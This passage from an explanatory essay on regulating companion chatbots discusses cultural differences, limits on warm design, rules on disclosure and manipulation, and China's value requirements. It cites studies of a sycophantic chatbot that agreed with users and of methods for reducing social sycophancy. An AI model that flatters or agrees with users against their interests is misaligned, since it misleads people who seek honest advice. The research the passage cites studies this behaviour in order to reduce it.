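Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used differences between countries to argue against blanket restrictions on human-like design. A limit on warm language might lower trust in one country and make little difference in another. The effects could also vary with how people normally seek support. Ibrahim and colleagues say the effects of their chatbot that agreed with users might be larger, smaller or even reversed in a culture with different norms.

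Rules about the content of advice are harder to write, because they need some standard of good advice. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* acknowledges that the human judgements it used to evaluate its models come partly from Reddit users, whose norms don't represent every culture, and leaves open whose judgements a chatbot should match. For example, some families would think it only slightly rude to give a week's notice before missing a wedding, while others would find it hard to forgive missing the wedding at all, however expensive the flights were.

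Cultural differences are a reasonable argument against a worldwide limit on warmth or a single standard for verdicts. They are a much weaker argument against rules on disclosure, manipulation or letting people leave, which don't depend on how affectionate a chatbot ought to be. The evidence on these differences is rough, and nobody seems to have tested the same warning or neutral chatbot in several countries.

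National rules can also introduce the government's moral views into chatbots' advice. China's measures forbid human-like services from generating content that goes against "socialist core values" and require their training data to conform to those values. If a user there asks a companion chatbot what they owe their parents, the answer may suit local customs, but state rules will also have influenced it.
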